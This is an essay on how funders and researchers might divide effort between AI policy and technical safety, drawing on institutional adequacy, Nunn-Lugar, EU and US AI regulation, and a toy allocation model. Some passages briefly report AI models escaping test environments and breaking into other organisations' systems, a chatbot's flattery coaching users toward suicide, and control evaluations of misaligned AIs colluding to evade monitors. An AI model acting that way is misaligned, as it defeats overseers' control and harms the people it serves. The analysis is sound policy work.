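# Dividing Effort Between AI Governance and Technical AI Safety When the Competence of Institutions Is Uncertain

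## Policy work, technical work and company-based work

Some researchers, officials and donors think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and they devote money and careers to making one less likely. They can try to change government rules on AI, research how to make AI systems safe, or work through the companies that build those systems. How much good each approach does depends partly on how competently governments and companies will handle the danger, which nobody knows in advance.

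A hypothetical foundation has $10 million to spend this year on governance or technical projects. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Before the name change, its standing *Request for proposals* for governance projects offered first grants that usually ran from $200,000 to $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered $50,000 to $5 million for technical projects. At the top of those ranges, the foundation could fund five new policy groups for a year, two technical projects, or some mixture. A hypothetical researcher who has just finished a doctorate in machine learning has three offers: a fellowship in a government office, a post in a university laboratory that studies how AI models deceive people, and a job on the safety team of a large AI company. Both the foundation and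 the researcher would find the choice easier if they knew how governments and companies were going to behave over the next ten years.

Most of this work addresses the danger of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals nobody gave it and harms people in the process. The other main worry is deliberate misuse. Misalignment matters most for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A frontier developer is a company whose models are among the most capable at a given time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

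With those terms in hand, the three kinds of work are these:

- Policy work, or governance work, is research, advice, advocacy and training meant to change the rules, agreements and public institutions that govern AI. A lawyer who works out how liability law should apply to AI companies is doing policy work. So is a programme that trains people for government posts, such as the Horizon Institute for Public Service Fellowship.
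- Technical work is research on making AI systems safe, or on measuring whether they are. One example is the control evaluation, in which researchers test whether misaligned AIs could get round the people and software watching them, for instance by colluding. Another is activation monitoring, in which researchers build small detectors that read a model's internal signals and flag harmful behaviour.
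- Company-based work is an attempt to reduce risk by joining, funding or advising frontier developers. A researcher might take a job on a developer's safety team. An outside adviser might help a company to decide, ahead of time, which test results should make it stop.

### Where the categories overlap

These definitions overlap. Policy work and technical work are defined by their content, while company-based work is defined by where it is done. An experiment on activation monitoring is technical work at a university, but at Google DeepMind it is both technical and company-based. Such work is harder for outside funders to support than for researchers to join. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund projects inside for-profit companies but expected to do so rarely, for logistical reasons.

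Model evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, are hard to classify, even within one funder's categories. Someone who designs them could have applied to Open Philanthropy under four headings. In its governance call, Open Philanthropy listed them under both "technical AI governance", beside cybersecurity, and "frontier company policy", beside outside audits. In its technical call, it marked control evaluations as one of its favourite topics and pointed applicants to a separate call for capability evaluations.

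Hardware verification aims to let outsiders check how a company is using its AI chips without learning the company's secrets. The daily work is chip design and cryptography, which looks technical, but chips that allow such checks lower risk only if a law or treaty requires companies to use them and somebody verifies that they do. Safety standards involve all three categories of work, since engineers draft them, a company may adopt them voluntarily, and a legislature may later make them binding.

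For the foundation's purposes, a project's label matters less than who has to act before the project does any good. A cheap training method that makes models safer helps only if developers adopt it, which they may want to do anyway. The verification chip helps only if governments agree on a rule, manufacturers build the chip and inspectors do their jobs. The more groups that have to act, the more a project's value depends on how well institutions work.

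### Institutional adequacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, provides a vocabulary for how well institutions work. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced his new book on "civilizational dysfunction and outperformance" in a newsletter (MIRI, 2017) and put the chapters online that November. The book is not mainly about AI. In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky asks when a person can reasonably expect to do something unusually well, and his answer depends on how much the rest of society has left undone.

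*Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) defines adequacy relative to a particular good at a particular price. A part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken every obvious opportunity to do so at that price. If such an opportunity remains, that part of society is inadequate at that task, though it may still be good at others.

His main example is the formula that doctors feed directly into the bloodstream of newborns who cannot digest food. From 1961 its fat came from soybean oil, and many of the babies suffered liver and brain damage. Yudkowsky cites a trial in infants who already had liver damage from soybean oil. Of the 42 who received fish oil, three died and one needed a liver transplant (about 9 per cent in total). Of the 49 who stayed on soybean oil, twelve died and six needed a transplant (about 37 per cent). By his account, in 2012 only one hospital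 in the United States could supply the fish-oil formula, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines.

Yudkowsky asks why this outcome lasted even though nobody wanted it, and he sorts the causes into three groups. Sometimes the people who decide are not the people who benefit. A large trial could have settled the question, but journals and universities reward discoveries far more than confirmations, so whoever ran and paid for the trial would have gained little. Sometimes the people who know cannot convince others. A doctor who warned about soybean oil was competing with everyone who was warning about something else, and listeners had no easy way to tell which warnings were sound. And sometimes each person is making a sensible choice given what everyone else does, so no one can improve matters by changing course alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

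He illustrates the trap with a toy model of research in which each project needs a researcher and a grantmaker, the same two roles as in the foundation's problem. Researchers will take up any project that yields at least two citations per working day, and grantmakers will fund any project that brings them enough prestige. Every project that meets both conditions gets done, but one that meets neither does not, even if it would save a great many lives. If grantmakers cared about saving lives, adding one researcher who cared only about that would be enough, because she would pick up the best neglected project and find money for it. But when grantmakers want prestige, nobody will fund her. A lone altruistic grantmaker similarly struggles to find someone to do the work. The project may not happen even if a fair number of researchers and grantmakers want it to.

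Scott Alexander reviewed his own account of the fish-oil case in Astral Codex Ten's *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story* and concluded that it was basically true, with a few details wrong. The medical evidence is also less clear than the trial figures suggest. A 2021 post on the medical blog gutsandgrowth, *Parenteral Nutrition the Scar Remains*, criticised one comparison of the two oils because the infants on fish oil received 1 gram of fat per kilogram of body weight a day, while those on soybean oil received 3. Some of the liver damage may have come from the amount of fat rather than its source. If so, the remedy was less obvious than Yudkowsky's account suggests, though the failure to run a large and fair trial is part of his complaint. Outsiders who call an institution inadequate can be wrong about the facts it was being cautious about.

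Another of Yudkowsky's examples is about a remedy that hospitals adopted late. Infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins, killed about 60,000 patients a year in the United States, and a five-item checklist with items such as hand-washing was known to cut these infections by half or more. For years he used this as his standard case of an inexpensive remedy that nobody adopted. When he checked again in 2015, hospitals had begun to use the checklist and infections had fallen by 43 per cent, but only after a very large number of avoidable deaths.

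In AI, institutional adequacy is how well governments, international bodies and AI companies notice serious risks, understand them and act on them in time. Civilizational adequacy is the same idea applied to society as a whole. Yudkowsky's causes of inadequacy apply fairly well to AI. A company that delays a model for safety bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A minister hears many warnings about many technologies and may be unable to judge which are sound. Each developer might be willing to slow down if its rivals did, but not alone. A general wish to avoid disaster is therefore weak evidence that institutions will succeed on AI, though none of this proves that they will fail.

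### Several questions inside one

Whether institutions are adequate is too broad a question to act on. In early 2022, Raymond Arnold, a moderator of the online forum LessWrong who posts there as Raemon, tried to break it into more specific ones. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), where he proposed them, was a public discussion of written debates between Yudkowsky and other AI safety researchers. Arnold suspected that much of the disagreement over AI strategy came down to whether civilization is "generally adequate or not". He asked whether the major AI organisations would realise that AI could end the world, whether they had any process for handling that, and whether the process was good enough. He also asked whether government intervention would make a catastrophe more or less likely, how quickly the field takes up new advances, how many sensible people are thinking about the problem,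 and what facts would change someone's mind.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who had taken part in the debates, replied to him that the companies would clearly see the danger, since they had safety teams working on it. Their process for checking models looked weaker. Another participant asked whether, before switching on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the laboratories had estimated the chance that it would kill everyone. Shah was nearly certain that they had not, presumably because they were confident that the model was too weak. He expected safety teams to make such checks in future but was less sure what their colleagues outside those teams thought. He leaned positive on governments, because companies trade safety against speed and even badly designed rules are unlikely to make them faster. That answer left out a military race to build AI. He leaned negative when he included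 the race, and he called his view on this very unstable.

These are one researcher's opinions from 2022, and what institutions have done since then is better evidence of how they behave. The opinions are still useful because they show why adequacy shouldn't be treated as a single score. A company can employ people who understand the danger but give them no procedure for stopping anything. A government can regulate commercial AI sensibly while its defence ministry makes matters worse.

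Shah did not think that adequacy was the main source of disagreement. Differences over how intelligence works seemed far more important to him, although he granted that changing his mind about institutions would shift his estimate of the risk somewhat. His plan still relies on institutions in two ways. Once researchers find a way to align AI systems that takes few resources compared with making them capable, developers have to use it, and regulators have to catch the ones who do not. He also said that his views on Arnold's questions would be moved by a theory that predicts how society responds to ordinary matters, such as seatbelt rules and property taxes, as well as famous ones like COVID. That seems a fair standard, and neither the fish-oil story nor the checklist meets it, since Yudkowsky picked both because they were failures.

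### Baseline action and responsiveness

Even if the foundation has worked through Arnold's list and reached a view, it may still not know what to fund, because it is easy to confuse an institution's baseline action with its responsiveness. Baseline action is what the institution would do about AI risk without any push from philanthropy. Responsiveness is how much more it does for each additional unit of outside effort.

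Suppose the foundation can spend $1 million on policy work in one of two countries. In the first, a ministry is already drafting a law that requires safety tests for powerful models, and parliament will pass much the same text whatever the foundation does. In the second, the government has no plans, but a few legislative aides would take up a workable draft if someone gave them one. The first country has the higher baseline, but the second is more responsive, so the money does more in the second. The foundation would be wrong to dismiss policy work in the second country because its government is doing nothing, or to fund work in the first because its government is impressive.

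The two facts can also go together. A government that is certain to legislate may not have settled the details, and a little expert advice could then improve a law that will bind everyone. Another government may do nothing and ignore all advice. Officials who do respond to advice may not respond as a funder wants, since hearing that AI is extremely powerful may lead them to build it faster.

Responsiveness also depends on who is pushing for change and how. In the fish-oil case, responsiveness was dismal for decades, and Yudkowsky argued that public outrage would not help because the story was too technical to spread. Yet the formula eventually won approval in the United States, and Astral Codex Ten gives most of the credit to one hospital pharmacist, Kathleen Gura. The system barely responded to outside alarm, but it slowly responded to a persistent specialist within it. For the researcher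 with three job offers, that difference may matter more than any general view of whether governments are competent.

Nearly all of Arnold's questions about companies and governments concern baseline action, as do most arguments over whether civilization is adequate. This may be partly because baseline action is easier to observe, since laws, budgets and company policies leave a public record. To measure responsiveness, the foundation would have to know what an institution would have done if nobody had pushed it.

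## How governments have responded to AI risk

A rough measure of a government's adequacy on AI risk is whether its officials noticed the danger, understood it, acted in time, and can enforce what they decided. A government may do well on some of these and badly on others. None of them measures how responsive a government is to outside effort. The historian Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, tried to work out how much such effort had mattered to a nuclear security law that the US Congress passed in 1991.

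### The Nunn-Lugar programme

When the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, and some seemed likely to reach terrorists or hostile states. Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, an account of Open Philanthropy's early AI policy grants, opens with the American response as an example of how much policy work can do about a dangerous technology.

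Soskis recounts that foundations had been paying for the groundwork for years. The Carnegie Corporation, a large American foundation, started a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983. The MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5 million over five years. The two foundations then paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Its main product was *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study by Ashton Carter and others at Harvard that examined how Moscow could lose control of its nuclear weapons.

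Senator Sam Nunn was already worried before he saw the study. He had visited Moscow soon after the failed coup of August 1991, and with Representative Les Aspin he proposed a package of humanitarian aid and help with securing and dismantling weapons. Many in Congress were hostile and the White House gave little support, so they withdrew the proposal on 13 November. Six days later Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter to brief Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican. Carter stayed afterward to draft a bill with the senators' aides, and two days later he repeated his briefing to sixteen senators over breakfast. The Senate passed the bill by 86 votes to 8 within nine days of the first briefing, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December.

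The law paid for former Soviet states to secure and destroy weapons. Spending began at $400 million a year and later passed $1 billion a year across three agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012). The *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) from DTRA, the Pentagon agency in charge, lists 7,616 warheads "deactivated" by 31 May 2013, or 82.2 per cent of the target for 2018, and 926 intercontinental missiles destroyed. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left. Muehlhauser writes that the programme dismantled or eliminated the warheads, which is a slightly bigger claim than the official one. One account that Soskis collected describes contractors separating warheads from their missiles and taking them to secure sites in Russia, which makes the warheads much safer but does not destroy them.

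It is harder to say how much of this the foundations caused. Nunn failed without Carter's study and succeeded with it a few weeks later, and several senators who had opposed the earlier proposal changed their minds, which suggests the study helped. But by then Nunn also had a Republican ally and a narrower bill, and Soviet experts had come to Washington to ask for help. Sara Kutchesfahani's dissertation, one of Soskis's main sources, credits those experts above anyone else with conveying the urgency. Soskis concluded that Nunn might have passed something similar without the study, though almost certainly not as fast, and speed mattered a lot because the Soviet state was weeks from its end. The chance of success without the foundations was therefore already fairly high, because one powerful senator cared, and their main contribution was probably to make Congress act sooner.

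In the Nunn-Lugar case, Congress did well at noticing the problem, understanding it and acting in time. The case is a poor guide to enforcement, because the recipients wanted the money, whereas most AI laws impose costs that companies would rather avoid. Russia also gave up less than the totals imply, according to Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general. In *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program* (2015), he writes that four former Soviet states had received $8.79 billion by 2012, and that the nuclear missiles they scrapped were all near the end of their service lives. Russia decided in 2012 not to renew the programme, and the remaining work there stopped at the end of 2014. The United States continued the programme elsewhere, and it now operates in more than 30 countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

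Dvorkin also compares two recipients of the same American programme, whose institutions differed considerably in how well they ran the work. In Ukraine, one deputy defence minister controlled everything from customs inspections to contracts, and the work went almost flawlessly. In Russia, several ministries with their own rules shared each project, and a plan to put one body in charge of each project failed because nobody wanted to lose a source of funding.

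In the early years of the Nunn-Lugar programme, the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, complained that the programme had turned into a Pentagon bureaucracy and done relatively little. That judgement looks premature given the 2013 tally. A better reason for caution is that Muehlhauser picked the case because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how often governments do well. He uses it only to show that policy can have a large effect, and does not claim that AI resembles unsecured nuclear warheads.

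### The European Union

The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts that cover general-purpose models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic sell. The European Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

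The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, used its powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the questions covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers fall short, the Office can take the stronger step of evaluating the model itself.

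The Office then had to deal with real accidents. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated this as the law's first trial. In early November, the Commission sent both companies further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports the reasons that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave journalists in Lisbon. She said the companies had filed the incident reports that the Act requires, but the Commission still did not know how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their AI agents were doing.

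That account is unusually candid about how much a regulator knows. EU regulators learned of the danger partly from news reports, and their understanding of it depends on companies that may not have the facts either. A duty to report incidents helps only when the developer has detected them.

In December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relayed a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that the European Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over cyberattacks and might begin that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The legal basis is also uncertain because the AI Act contains exemptions for research, so officials may have to argue that what went wrong inside a company's own tests was a failure to assess risk. An investigation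 could also worsen the EU's dispute with President Trump, who accuses it of using its technology laws to target American firms.

The EU has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It has moved faster against a more familiar harm, banning AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about such tools on their services. The ban is weak evidence about how officials would handle an AI system that might one day escape human control, because the victims and the remedy are easy to identify with a fake nude but not with such a system.

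Most of the European record is baseline action, meaning steps that would have been taken anyway. The EU AI Act had set the start date for enforcement powers in 2024, and the incidents prompted the extra questions. But donor-funded groups are close to the process. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a bulletin from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes civil society groups urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge academic who has long studied catastrophic risk, chairs the Act's Scientific Panel. The AI Office has also briefed the Act's advisory forum on the automation of AI research, a subject that a regulator concerned only with current products could ignore. These are good signs that EU institutions understand the risks, but they fall well short of showing that any group changed a decision.

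### Washington

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and for much of 2025 and 2026 the federal debate was about whether states could pass their own or federal law would override state laws (preemption). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. It also reports that Trump signed an executive order that December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and that the White House asked in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

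On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, voted to seek comment on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FTC has also been investigating leading AI companies, and these investigations may eventually test enforcement. The White House accord with AI companies of September 2026 is voluntary, so it cannot provide such a test.

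The federal government has done little about catastrophic risk from AI, and the executive branch has worked against some of the people trying to do more. Congress has been more open to change. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July the pair introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover the very largest systems. The bill would stop states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would reverse much of that restriction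 by allowing state laws stricter than the federal one, an arrangement known as floor preemption.

The most likely cause is the election sixteen days earlier. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That poll is a rough measure of political will on catastrophic risk, since it groups people who dislike a data centre near their home with people who fear extinction. The new outline does go further on the most serious dangers. It would reportedly require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. But Trahan may have to go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

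More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety that plans to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction. But when Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, left open the possibility of a select panel on AI, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Russia's ministries resisted having a single manager for Nunn-Lugar projects for much the same reason.

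The government's longest enforcement record is on advanced chips, whose export to China it restricts. The Commerce Department has plainly been responsive in this area, but first to a company and then to a scandal. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell one of its powerful chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Commerce agents had also spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling. According to a New York Times account that Lau and colleagues summarise, the investigation lasted until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents and the case moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In November 2026,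 while Nvidia's dealings were in the headlines, Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist and issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips abroad.

### The American states

States have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. That total overstates the attention to catastrophic risk, because state AI bills also cover topics such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety.

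The fate of a state bill under pressure is more informative than the number of state laws. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and giving whistleblowers a right to sue. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died, according to *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Fiefia later beat a sitting senator from his own party by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 per cent. He plans to reintroduce the bill next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

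Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were still pending. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the tech trade group CCIA had asked him to veto. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year federal freeze. State governments do respond to outside effort, but the White House and the industry are also pressing them, and have so far won about as often as they have lost.

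Non-profit groups have taken part in these fights. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, opposed the executive order, the White House framework and the FTC's proposal in turn, and Fiefia co-chairs a task force on state AI policy at Future Caucus, a non-profit network of younger lawmakers. This doesn't show that either group changed an outcome. EPIC also objected to Colorado's replacement law, but the governor signed it. Separating these groups' influence from that of voters, companies and lawmakers who already held the same views would take research like Soskis's.

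### London, Beijing and the prospect of a treaty

Britain still has no frontier AI bill, so it has little to enforce against the hazards that most concern the foundation. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The dialogue addresses the military race that made Rohin Shah pessimistic about government involvement, but it does not bind either government. Uuk reports that Brussels was also looking towards a global AI agreement after the American elections. These developments are better evidence that leaders have noticed the problem than that they can agree on a remedy.

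### Two readings of the record

An optimist would point out that most of this is recent. The serious incidents became public in the summer of 2026. By December the EU had questioned the companies repeatedly and was reportedly preparing investigations, American lawmakers had organised across party lines, and a leading House bill had grown to cover AI that builds better AI. Nunn's first proposal also failed, but a crisis, a good briefing and a Republican partner won over the Senate within two weeks. On this view, governments are slow until something frightens them, and then prepared experts can persuade them to act quickly.

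A pessimist could point out that the EU has so far only sent letters and that Trahan has published only an outline of her new bill. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, relies on a voluntary accord and a few state laws that the federal government may challenge. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the panel that Keith covered, and Colorado passed a law and rolled back much of it within two years. The Nunn-Lugar program also had an easier task, because Congress was paying for something that the former Soviet states wanted.

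The optimist is right that governments now notice AI risk, but they have mostly noticed after something went wrong, which is little comfort if the first serious failure is also the catastrophe. The pessimist has the better case on enforcement for now, although Europe's enforcement powers were only four months old in December, which left little time to see whether they would fail. Whether governments will act in time is harder to judge, because it depends on how fast AI advances as well as on what officials do.

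Even a government that passes all four tests might make matters worse. Muehlhauser was unsure whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, for example by shifting development to countries with lower safety standards. He calls this sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether reaching a goal would help or harm.

For the foundation, the record is more encouraging about how governments respond to pressure than about what they do without it. Legislators, governors and federal departments changed course several times in two years, but the White House, Nvidia and voters pushed them at least as visibly as anyone worried about catastrophe did. The clearest link between a foundation's grants and a national law is still the one Soskis traced back to 1991, which began with years of research grants made before anyone knew there would be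 a crisis.

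## How institutional adequacy changes the return on each kind of work

A method for making AI safe can prevent harm only after someone invents it and developers adopt it. Technical work mostly produces these methods, and policy work mostly gets developers to adopt them. The return on each therefore depends on how much of the other there is, and the competence of governments and companies affects the value of technical work as well as policy work.

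### Lowering the alignment tax or paying it

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that a developer accepts to make a system safe. If a company could finish a powerful model in ten months or a safe version in fourteen, the tax is four months. In a 2019 talk summarised in the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping a group of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by making existing algorithms easier to align or by speeding up work on algorithms that are already easier to align.

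Policy work mostly helps get companies to accept the burdens of safety, and technical work mostly helps reduce those burdens. Suppose that making a model safe would delay its release by four months. A law against releasing untested models could make the company accept the full delay. A better training method might cut the delay to two weeks, which the company might accept without a law.

Some recent AI failures suggest that developers often don't adopt fixes that already exist. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard, described three such failures in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. One version of ChatGPT flattered its users so heavily that it sometimes coached them towards suicide. Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler, and some months later it let people make pictures of others undressed. Casper said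 that by the end of 2023, researchers understood all of these problems well enough to prevent them. For every catastrophe that surprises a careful developer, he expects ten or a hundred from people who ignore good practice or want to do harm. His examples show that a known fix can go unused, but they are small failures with simple fixes, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone will find a fix for the problems of much more capable systems.

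Developers have some reason to adopt safety methods without outside pressure. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* grants that safety will become critical to usefulness as AI systems act more independently, since nobody wants an unreliable agent. But it warns against relying on markets and institutions to make AI safe by default, because they adapt more slowly than AI advances. On that view, developers will adopt some safety methods unprompted, but may do so too late.

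### An illustrative model

A toy model makes it easier to see how baseline action and responsiveness affect the choice. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured any of its quantities. Let the chance of avoiding a catastrophe be

t × (b + r·g)

where t is the share of all effort that goes to technical work and g is the share that goes to policy work, so that t + g = 1. The t at the front is also the chance that a workable safety method exists. The bracket is the chance that developers use it. They use it with probability b if nobody pushes them (baseline action), and each unit of policy work adds r to that probability (responsiveness).

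An extra unit of technical work raises the chance of success by b + r·g, because that is how likely developers are to use what the research produces. An extra unit of policy work raises it by r·t, because pressure to adopt a method achieves nothing unless the method exists. At the best split these two gains are equal. Setting b + r·g equal to r·t, and replacing g with 1 − t, gives

t = 1/2 + b/(2r)

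The technical share cannot exceed 1, so when b is as large as r or larger, all the effort should go to technical work.

| Baseline action (b) | Responsiveness (r) | Best technical share | Best policy share | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 65% | 35% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 32% |

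When institutions would do nothing by themselves (b = 0), the best split is half and half, however weakly they respond to policy work. Neither kind of work would have any effect alone, because institutions would use the research only if policy work promoted it.

Now suppose the foundation had assumed b = 0.6 and r = 1, and then learns that baseline action is only 0.3. It should raise the policy share from 20 to 35 per cent. If it then learns that responsiveness is 0.5 and not 1, it should return the share to 20 per cent. Halving both quantities leaves the best split unchanged, although the chance of success falls from 64 to 32 per cent. Learning that institutions are less adequate than expected is therefore a reason for more policy work if baseline action is lower, for less if responsiveness is lower, and for no change if both are lower by the same proportion.

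The governments' record looked better on responsiveness than on baseline action. In this model, that would favour policy work, except that r measures only how they respond to people trying to reduce catastrophic risk.

### Testing the model's assumptions

The shares in the table describe everyone's effort combined. Suppose b = 0.3 and r = 1, and other funders have already committed $75 million to technical work and $15 million to policy. With the foundation's $10 million, the total is $100 million, and the best split is $65 million for technical work and $35 million for policy. Policy is $20 million short of that, so the foundation should put its whole $10 million into policy instead of dividing its own budget 65/35.

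The even split at b = 0 depends on the assumption that technical effort has no diminishing returns. If researchers need four times the money to make twice the progress, t becomes the square root of t in the formula, and the best technical share at b = 0 drops from a half to a third. With b = 0.3 and r = 1, it drops from 65 per cent to 43 per cent. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but a higher baseline still favours technical work, and higher responsiveness still favours policy work.

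The model also assumes that no safety research happens unless philanthropists pay for it. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that developers have strong commercial reasons to make their systems do what people want. It advises governments and foundations to support the alignment research that most reduces large-scale risk relative to how much it adds to usefulness, because companies are less likely to do it. Money for research that mainly makes products better might only replace what a company would have spent. If companies supply the equivalent of 0.3 units of technical effort without philanthropic funding, the formula becomes (0.3 + t) × (b + r·g). With b = 0.3 and r = 1, the best technical share falls from 65 per cent to 50, because the research companies already do offsets institutions' existing willingness to use it.

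The most important assumption is that success needs both kinds of work, but Christiano's distinction does not require this. In the earlier example, a company faces a four-month tax. If it would tolerate a delay of only one month, researchers could close the gap alone by shortening the delay, or advocates could do so by raising the company's tolerance. If removing a month of delay costs less than adding a month of tolerance, the foundation should spend everything on research.

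Policy work might also succeed without any safety method, for instance through a treaty that stops anyone from building the most dangerous systems. Suppose that technical work would succeed 40 per cent of the time if it received all the effort, that policy work would succeed 30 per cent of the time on the same terms, and that either success is enough. If half the effort gives half the chance, an even split succeeds 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than putting everything into technical work. But if institutions also have a 50 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe without help, putting all the effort into technical work gives a total chance of 70 per cent, because the research matters only in the half of cases where institutions fail. Putting it all into policy gives 80 per cent, if policy work adds its full 30 percentage points to the institutions' chance.

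That reverses the earlier result, since competent institutions now lower the return on technical work. The disagreement is about how catastrophe would be avoided. Someone who expects developers to build very powerful systems whatever governments do should treat the two kinds of work as complements, because those systems will need a safety method that developers actually use. Someone who hopes for a lasting halt should treat them more as substitutes. The first expectation seems closer to the situation in 2026, when no government had stopped anyone from building these systems. Even a halt would need technical researchers to use the time if it lasted only a few years.

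### When safety research leads to more risk-taking

Even a safety method that works and that every developer adopts may not reduce risk by much. People often respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. The essay *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 study by Peltzman in which drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many studies in other areas have found little or no such effect. The essay suggests that training AI models on human feedback made them more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

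Guest and colleagues call one version of this the "dangerous valley". Suppose that releasing a system brings its developer a profit of 10 and society a benefit of 10, while a catastrophe would cost the developer 100 and society 10,000. At a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, the developer expects to lose 20 in order to gain 10, so it holds the system back. If researchers cut the risk to 5 per cent, the developer expects to lose only 5 and releases the system, but society's expected loss is 500. Society gains from the release only if the risk is below 0.1 per cent. Guest and colleagues propose licensing as a remedy, so that a regulator could block a release whose risk is acceptable to the company but not to everyone else. In this example, cutting the risk to 5 per cent would do no harm under an adequate regulator, because the regulator would block the release.

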